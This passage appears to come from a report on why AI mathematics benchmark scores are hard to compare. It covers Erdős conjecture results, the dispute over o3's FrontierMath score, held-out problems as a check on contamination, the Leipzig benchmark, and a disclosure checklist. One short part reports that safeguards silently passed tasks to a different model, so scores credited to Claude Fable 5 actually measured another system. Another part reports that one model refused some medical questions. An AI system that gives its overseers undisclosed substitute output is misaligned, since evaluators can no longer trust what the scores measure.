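These calculations treat the 68 conjectures as independent, but some are related. Bloom chose problems so that solving one would not immediately solve another, apart from the three Hadwiger–Nelson conjectures. He and Adamczewski note that one new insight into Sidon sets might still settle all seven problems about those sets, though this would surprise them.

In the extreme case, a model would solve either all seven Sidon problems or none of them, and likewise for the three Hadwiger–Nelson conjectures. The list would then be equivalent to 60 independent problems, and the upper bound on the success rate for a score of zero would rise only from 4.3% to 4.9%. The effect would be much larger if this were true of all the problems in a field. With 20 independent groups of problems, a score of zero would be compatible with a success rate of up to 14%.

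Three of the five problems Astra solved (74, 548 and 571) are about graphs. If Astra is good at graph theory, its score depends heavily on how many graph problems Bloom included. An evaluator can check this by listing the solutions by topic, and can calculate intervals by resampling whole topics instead of single problems.

### What one verified solution proves

This uncertainty does not affect the solutions themselves. A single Lean proof is enough to show that this model, in this configuration, could solve this open problem, and to refute the claim that AI systems cannot solve such problems without human guidance.

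The number of failed attempts doesn't weaken the proof either, because more attempts can't make a false theorem provable. In HorizonMath's numerical checks, by contrast, trying more formulas makes an accidental match more likely. Failed attempts at a proof still affect the cost and the success rate.

Problem 548, for example, is a 1962 conjecture by Erdős and Vera Sós that a graph with enough edges must contain every possible tree of a given size. Mathematicians had proved many special cases. Astra proved the full conjecture in one of three attempts, with an argument that Adamczewski and Bloom call "surprisingly short and elegant". One success in three attempts gives a very uncertain estimate of Astra's reliability, but that one proof settles the conjecture.

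### OpenAI's October release and its denominator

Announced results often have the opposite weakness, with many solutions but no clear count of attempts. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions to ten problems and said it had spent less than $2,000 on each. Willison (2026) pointed out that the company had not said how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If there were 90 such failures, the average cost per solution could have been up to $20,000, compared with at most $2,000 if there were none.

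On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 problems, all by an unreleased model. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the release includes statistics on the problems attempted, and TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) gives the total as about 4,000. Marcus (2026), in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, complained on 7 October that "we know nothing about the failure rate", though OpenAI had disclosed these statistics. The total is enough for a crude success rate, which depends on what counts as a success. The numbers in the table use the percentages that Leech and colleagues reported on 10 October.

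| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of about 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported solution or progress | 372 | 9% |
| A full solution | About 234 | 6% |
| A result with a complete Lean proof | About 156 | 4% |

Another 27% of the 372 were solutions to special cases. FrontierMath Erdős would give these no credit.

The number of papers is a poor guide to the number of independent results. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error led OpenAI to withdraw three papers, because two of them depended on a construction in the third. By 10 October, OpenAI had repaired 14 other papers. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal for research mathematics.

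The 9% figure and Astra's 3% differ in almost every respect, so we can't conclude from them that the unreleased model was three times as good.

| | OpenAI's October release | FrontierMath Erdős |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Unreleased internal model | GPT-6 Astra, before release |
| Problems | About 4,000 from many fields | 68 that Bloom chose as interesting and difficult |
| What counts | A solution, special case or other progress | A Lean proof or disproof |
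| Computing | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for the average result | At most $300 per problem |
| Attempts | One prompt to one agent for most results | One attempt per problem |
| Rate | 9% | 3% |

Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. The prompts are less comparable than they look because an evaluator can send the same prompt many times, so one prompt does not necessarily mean one attempt. The three-hour figure is an average over the published results, so it doesn't show how long the model spent on the roughly 3,600 problems without a published result.

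The 9% is based on about 4,000 problems, so its sampling error is only about one percentage point either way, but the differences in the table could shift the rate much further. The interval for the 3% reaches 10%, so the data could not distinguish the two rates even if the tests had been identical.

To compare the models, someone would have to run both on the same problems with the same budget and the same rule for success. The unreleased model's results on the 68 Erdős conjectures would be a useful start if OpenAI reported every attempt.

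### Why a low score is not a ceiling

By 29 October, Epoch AI listed 17 of the conjectures as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release. That is 25% of the list, on which the best official score two months earlier was 3%. Astra had solved five of the 17, so others had solved at least 12 that Astra had not. Astra had made repeated attempts at 56 of the 63 conjectures it never solved, so it had already failed more than once on at least five of those 12.

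The 25% is far above the 10% at the top of Astra's interval, but the interval was not wrong, because it accounted only for luck in which problems were on the list. A newer model, a larger budget or permission to write proofs in ordinary prose can raise the result by much more than sampling error would. A score of 0 of 68 therefore supports a statement such as "this model probably solves fewer than 4.3% of problems like these at $300 each in this scaffold", but not a forecast for next year's models or for the same model with a larger budget.

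The 17 is not a model's score either, because it pools the work of everyone who tried, including people, with no limit on spending and no record of most failures. It also doesn't show that the other 51 conjectures are beyond today's systems, since nobody has reported how extensively those systems have been tested on them.

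## Comparing scores across laboratories and evaluators

In December 2024 OpenAI reported that its new reasoning model, o3, had solved over 25% of FrontierMath. Epoch AI tested o3 after its release in April 2025 and measured about 10%. For the smaller o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32% and Epoch AI measured 11%. This is the best-documented dispute over a mathematics benchmark, with enough detail on record to test most of the proposed explanations.

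### Why OpenAI and Epoch AI disagreed about o3

FrontierMath then had three tiers of problems with known answers. At o3's launch, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that every available model scored below 2%. He said that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a 2025 essay by an employee of the European AI Office, reports OpenAI's claim that o3-mini, at high effort and with a Python tool, solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of the hardest tier.

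Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests and suggested that the gap might come from more computing power, a stronger scaffold or a different set of problems. OpenAI may have used the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch AI used 290.

If Epoch AI kept the older problems that it hadn't made public, the change of problems can't explain the whole gap between 32% and the 11% that Epoch AI measured. A score of 32% on 180 problems is about 58 solutions. Epoch AI's 290 problems leave out ten that it had made public. Even if the model had solved all ten of those and failed every newer problem, it would still have solved 48 of the 290, or 17%. For o3, the same calculation gives a minimum of 12%, so the change could explain most of its gap, but only if o3 failed every newer problem, which is unlikely.

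The scores by tier also suggest that the two o3-mini runs differed in more than the problems they used. OpenAI's score on the hardest tier was close to its overall score, whereas Epoch AI found that o3-mini at medium effort did much better on the easiest tier than on the other two.

Epoch AI's scaffold also has a Python tool, so the tool alone does not explain the gap in scores. OpenAI's scaffold may have been better in other ways, but Epoch AI lacked the details to check.

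The best evidence supports the explanation that OpenAI used more computing. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, had the model's reasoning from OpenAI's high-scoring o3-mini run. In a comment on the essay, he described it as an extremely long internal dialogue in which the model caught its own errors and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. Epoch AI's token budget at the time was a tenth of today's. Glazer also noted that OpenAI had announced two scores for each model, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. The lower scores are close to Epoch AI's measurements, so the two organisations may have disagreed very little about the models under ordinary settings.

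The o3 model had also changed. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reports that OpenAI's December score came from a prerelease version, and BusinessGhana adds that this version used more computing power than the public one. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*, reports that OpenAI described the released model as "tuned for speed". Evaluators often have to test a different version from the one behind the developer's result. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, for example, covers a public model that Google called a "variation" of the one that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

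More computing, probably in a scaffold built to use it, is the most likely main cause of both gaps, though the new problems and the new version of o3 may also have contributed. OpenAI kept its lead despite the lower scores. Crouse reports that its models took the first four places in Epoch AI's April results. But comparing o3's 25% with the other models' 2% would have greatly overstated that lead.

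### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Some people suspected that OpenAI's models did well on FrontierMath because the company already had the problems. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI paid for 300 problems, owns them, and has the statements and solutions to most of them. Epoch AI may test any model on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

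Epoch AI also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that an AI company was paying for them. Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have told them more.

OpenAI agreed verbally not to train models on the FrontierMath material. Outsiders cannot check whether a company has kept such a promise. Even a company that honors it can run each experimental model on the problems and keep the changes that raise the score. OpenAI staff have said that the company did not use FrontierMath to guide the development of o1 or o3.

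Epoch AI planned a set of 50 problems whose solutions OpenAI would never receive, to allow an independent check. The set was unfinished when the dispute began, so nobody could use it to check the original o3 score. By the time of GPT-5.4, Epoch AI was withholding the solutions to 53 of the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. In Tier 4, the harder set it added later, it withheld both the statements and solutions of 20 of the 48 private problems.

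### What the held-out problems show

If OpenAI's models benefit from the company's access to some of the problems, they should do better on those problems than on the rest. The table combines the splits Epoch AI published in *FrontierMath Tier 4*, *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* and its report on GPT-5.4. All of these splits predate the June 2026 correction of the benchmark.

| Model | Tier | OpenAI has the solutions | Held out |
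|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (either of two runs) | 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 1–3 | 123 of 237 (52%) | 22 of 53 (42%) |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the problems that OpenAI did not have. GPT-5.4 Pro failed 21 of the 28 problems whose solutions OpenAI had, so it had not memorised the answer key. Epoch AI found no evidence of overfitting in GPT-5.2 Pro's results.

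These numbers cannot rule out a smaller advantage. When success rates are near 40%, the rates for groups of 28 and 20 problems will differ by more than 28 percentage points about one time in twenty by chance, so an advantage of 10 or 15 points would usually go undetected.

The test also assumes that the two groups of problems are equally hard, but the held-out problems may well be easier. If the groups were equally hard, a gap as large as GPT-5.2 Pro's would arise by chance only about 3% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The figure for GPT-5.4 Pro is about 7%, and Epoch AI does not consider that gap statistically significant. If the held-out problems are easier, a real benefit from access could go undetected.

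Testing a model from a company without access to the problems would help measure the effect of difficulty alone. Suppose a Claude model solved 20% of the problems OpenAI has and 60% of the held-out ones. That 40-point gap would reflect only difficulty. GPT-5.4 Pro's gap was 30 points, so access would seem to have raised its score on the problems OpenAI has by about 10 points. This estimate would be very uncertain because there are so few problems.

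In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others. A gap that large would arise by chance nearly one time in five. This comparison tests only the effect of access to solutions, because OpenAI has the statements of all 290 problems.

The errors in the original answer key provide further evidence against memorisation. A model that had memorised a wrong answer would have lost a point when Epoch AI corrected it, yet scores rose for all models. Some of the errors were in the problem statements, so this argument applies only to the rest.

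Scores on Tier 4 are now close to the maximum. The table lists the scores given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) and the number of problems each score equals out of the 41 private problems in the corrected version.

| Model | Score | Problems, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | About 34 |
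| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 |

The correction removed seven Tier 4 problems, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems should remain. GPT-6 Astra failed only one problem in total, so it solved at least 12 of the held-out problems. Unless OpenAI has since gained access to more problems, access to the answers cannot explain that result. Anthropic's 88% also shows that a company without OpenAI's access can score very well.

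Astra's ten-point lead over Fable 5.1 is still weak evidence that Astra is better at mathematics, because the lead comes from four problems. If Fable 5.1 solved none that Astra missed, two equally good models would split those four problems this unevenly one time in eight.

### The Leipzig benchmark

Scores can also be hard to compare when one academic group runs every model. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 research-level questions with known answers, which 49 mathematicians wrote between April and mid-May 2026, most of them at a three-day workshop. Five models attempted each question once, without web search or code execution.

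| Model | Effort setting | Higher levels available | Token cap | Solved, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | xhigh | None | 128,000 | 44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | medium | high | 64,000 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | high | xhigh, max | 128,000 | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | high | max | 128,000 | 10 |
| Grok 4.3 | high | None | No setting | 6 |

Stump and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 at its highest effort level, but ran Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek at lower levels because those models timed out too often at their highest. DeepSeek's token cap was also a third of what the model allows. When a model timed out or returned an error, they reran it up to three times and marked the question wrong if it still failed.

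The way contributors chose their questions lowered these scores. A question qualified only if at least two of the five models failed it, and many contributors revised their questions after seeing the models' answers. Some of those failures must have been bad luck, so the models should score higher on a fresh run. In a second stage, the data company Surge AI ran three of the models 20 times on every question, and all three averaged higher scores than in the first stage.

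| Model | Runs that gave an answer | Correct runs | Solved at least once, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 69% | 52% | 75 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42% | 20% | 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65% | 15% | 44 |

GPT-5.5 leads on both measures. The order of the other two depends on the measure, because Gemini was more likely to be right on a given attempt but Claude solved more questions at least once. Claude solved 19 questions in only one to three of its 20 attempts.

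Gemini's score would have been much higher if it had finished every run. It was correct in 49% of the runs that produced an answer. The same accuracy in the remaining runs, which probably involved harder questions, would have put it just below GPT-5.5's actual 52%.

In a third stage, the settings and retry rules differed between companies. Stump and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 Pro on the ChatGPT website, which offers web search and code execution, and repeated any attempt that gave no answer. Surge AI ran Gemini 3.1 Pro Deep Think, and nobody repeated its 50 unanswered attempts. GPT-5.5 Pro was correct in 79% of 300 runs and Deep Think in 47%. Even if all 50 unanswered attempts had been correct, Deep Think would have reached only 64%, so the retries alone do not explain GPT-5.5 Pro's lead. Differences in tools or compute might explain part of it.

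In September, nine newer configurations each attempted the questions once, this time with web search. All except Gemini 3.8 Flash could also run code.

| Configuration | Solved, of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Pro | 91 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 88 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 41 |

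The OpenAI models ran at maximum effort and the Claude models at high effort. Stump and colleagues give a good reason for the difference: Claude's answers were the same at maximum effort but used twice as many tokens.

The published overlaps between models allow paired comparisons. GPT-6 Astra solved ten questions that Claude Opus 5.5 missed, and Opus solved four that Astra missed. Two equally good models would show a gap at least this large about 18% of the time, so the data do not establish which model is better. Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 is better supported. Astra solved 17 questions that Fable missed, and Fable solved five that Astra missed, a gap that would arise by chance less than 2% of the time.

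Gemini 3.8 Flash cannot be ranked from these results. It gave no answer to 41 questions, even after a second attempt, so its score could have been anywhere from 41 to 82. Stump and colleagues left out Grok 4.7 because a single trial used more than nine million input tokens and they had no way to limit the token use.

Another run shows how much settings can matter. GPT-5.6 Sol solved only 68 questions at xhigh effort with web search but no code execution. It often used its token budget on repeated searches, and it left 16 questions unanswered. With code execution and maximum effort, it solved 90. This 22-question difference is larger than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The unanswered questions can account for at most 16 of the 22, so Sol must also have correctly answered at least six questions that it had previously got wrong.

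GPT-5.5's lead in the spring test is therefore reliable for the configurations used, but its size does not measure capability alone. In September, OpenAI's best models and Claude Opus 5.5 were too close to rank. The increase from 44 to 91 between the two tests is even harder to interpret, because the later models had more tools and all came out after the questions became public in June.

### How laboratories report their own scores

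Companies' release pages are often the first source of a new model's scores. OpenAI's page for GPT-6 Astra states that its scores are "the maximum at any effort". This helps readers who want to know the most a model can do, but the highest score across several effort levels, like the highest across several prompts, is partly due to luck.

OpenAI ran its own models in its research environment or through its API, and warns that ChatGPT may give slightly different results. The page does not give the number of attempts behind each score. GPT-5.6 Sol's 83.0% on FrontierMath may be an average over several runs, since solving 34 of 41 problems in a single run would give 82.9%.

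Some of the most useful information is in the footnotes. On a cybersecurity test built from recent software flaws, the main table lists GPT-6 Astra at 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 5.5%. According to a footnote, Sol's low score was an artefact of a 300-turn limit, and it reached 11.5% when it hit fewer limits. The higher score cuts Astra's lead from about sevenfold to a little over threefold.

The scores a company reports for other companies' models come from several sources. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself on one medical test and switched to Opus 5 whenever Fable 5.1 refused to answer. On two other tests, the scores it lists for Fable came from Mythos. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the current Fable and Mythos are one model with different safeguards, so they can behave differently on requests that the safeguards block.

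Safeguards caused a more serious problem for independent testers of Claude Fable 5. When the safeguards intervened, another model answered instead, so the scores for those tasks measured the other model. Testers could not easily tell which model had answered. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that this substitution happened on every task in one programming benchmark.

Anthropic also publishes a long technical document, called a system card, with each major release. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company corrected the effort level at which the model had done best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, from "max effort" to high. A reader who tried to reproduce the result from the original version would have used the wrong setting and missed that the model did better at high effort than at max.

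According to Google DeepMind's separate methods document, *Model Evaluation* for Gemini 3 Deep Think, Gemini's scores are for single attempts unless otherwise stated, and the company averages several trials on small benchmarks. Most scores for other models are those their developers reported, at maximum reasoning where available. Google DeepMind's comparison table for the newer Gemini 4 lists no effort levels or numbers of attempts.

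A company that copies a competitor's published score avoids the suspicion that it tested its rival badly on purpose, but the scores in one row of its table may then come from different scaffolds and budgets. Terminal-Bench-Science, in which agents carry out scientific investigations on a command line, appears in all three companies' tables. Anthropic's figures here are as quoted by the software company Vellum, and Google labels its figures "AA", for the independent tester Artificial Analysis.

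| Model | Anthropic's table | OpenAI's table | Google's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 64.6% | 63.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 52.6% | 52.6% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.0% | 30.0% | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | 24.7% | 21.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.4% | 22.4% | – |

Fable 5 is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol in Anthropic's table and behind it in OpenAI's. Neither order means much, since Vellum gives standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points. Fable 5.1's drop from 52.6% to 43.3% matters more because it widens Astra's lead from 12 points to 20. A comparison between two models is more reliable when the same evaluator ran both and a second evaluator found a similar gap.

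### Early access for evaluators

Outside evaluators sometimes receive a model before its release so they can publish independent results on the same day as the company. Epoch AI tested GPT-5.4 this way. It also tested GPT-6 Astra before release, on the Erdős conjectures, and the lack of a public price caused the budget error described earlier.

An evaluator with early access may test a different version from the one customers receive. METR (2026), a nonprofit that assesses AI models, published its findings on Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but they date from 23 September and concern an early snapshot. METR was not paid and worked mainly through the API. It drafted the summary, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it. Readers should know about this arrangement, even if Anthropic changed nothing of substance.

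Deadlines can also affect a score. Epoch AI did not retry Grok 4's interrupted attempts on Tier 4 because the evaluation was urgent. Epoch AI disclosed that xAI paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits, and reported that it had signed no confidentiality agreement and kept full editorial control. It published a score of 2%, which a sponsor is unlikely to have wanted.

For FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI charges for access to its verifiers but commits to offering everyone the same terms. That removes the exclusive advantage OpenAI had with the older benchmark. A company that buys access can still test its models far more often than one that does not, so evaluators should report who has access.

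### Finding the cause of a gap

Each possible cause of a difference between two scores would leave different evidence in the runs. The table includes chance because it often explains the difference when the list of problems is short.

| Possible cause | What the runs should look like | Rerun that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination or access | The lead is concentrated on problems whose solutions the model could have seen | Both models, offline, on new or held-out problems |
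| Weak elicitation | The lower-scoring model stops early, submits nothing or struggles with its tools | Both models in the scaffold that suits the weaker one, with the same budget |
| Unequal budget | Many of the lower-scoring model's attempts end at a limit, and its successes often come close to it | Both models at several equal budgets |
| Real difference in capability | The lead appears on new problems, in more than one scaffold and at equal budgets | Both models on a new list, each with its best tested configuration |
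| Chance | The lead rests on a few problems, and repeated runs of one model differ by as much | Both models several more times on the same list |

The evaluator should read the existing logs before paying for any of these reruns. Counting unanswered questions and attempts that reached a limit takes almost no work, and it may be enough to show that the comparison was unfair. Each rerun should then change only one setting. The two GPT-5.6 Sol runs in Leipzig differed in both effort and code execution, so they do not show how much each contributed.

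Several causes can operate together, so removing one may leave part of the gap. For o3-mini, OpenAI could have run the released model in Epoch AI's scaffold, on Epoch AI's 290 problems, with the larger token allowance. A score near 32% would have suggested that the extra compute caused the gap. If the score had stayed near 11%, the scaffold, the problems or an unreleased version of the model would have been a more likely cause. At 20%, the extra compute would have explained a little under half of the gap.

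### What an evaluator should disclose

A reader cannot apply these tests without knowing how the evaluator obtained each score. The minimum is short enough to fit beside a results table:

- The exact model version, the date of the run, and whether the public can use that version. If a safeguard can hand requests to another model, the evaluator should report how often that happened.
- The version of the problem list, the number of problems attempted, and any problems excluded or corrected afterwards.
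- The effort level and any special mode, with the limits on tokens, time and money.
- The scaffold and its version, the prompt, the tools, and whether the model could search the web.
- The number of attempts per problem and the rule for combining them. A score chosen as the best of several configurations needs the number of configurations tried.
- The number of attempts that ended in an error, at a limit or without an answer, and the rule for retrying them, which should be the same for every model.
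- The tokens used and the cost, for failures as well as successes.
- The source of every competitor's score, including who ran the test and at what settings.
- Who paid for the benchmark and the evaluation, which companies have seen the problems or solutions, and whether a company could edit or delay the report.
- The result for each problem, so that readers can make paired comparisons. If the problems are private, numbered entries are enough.
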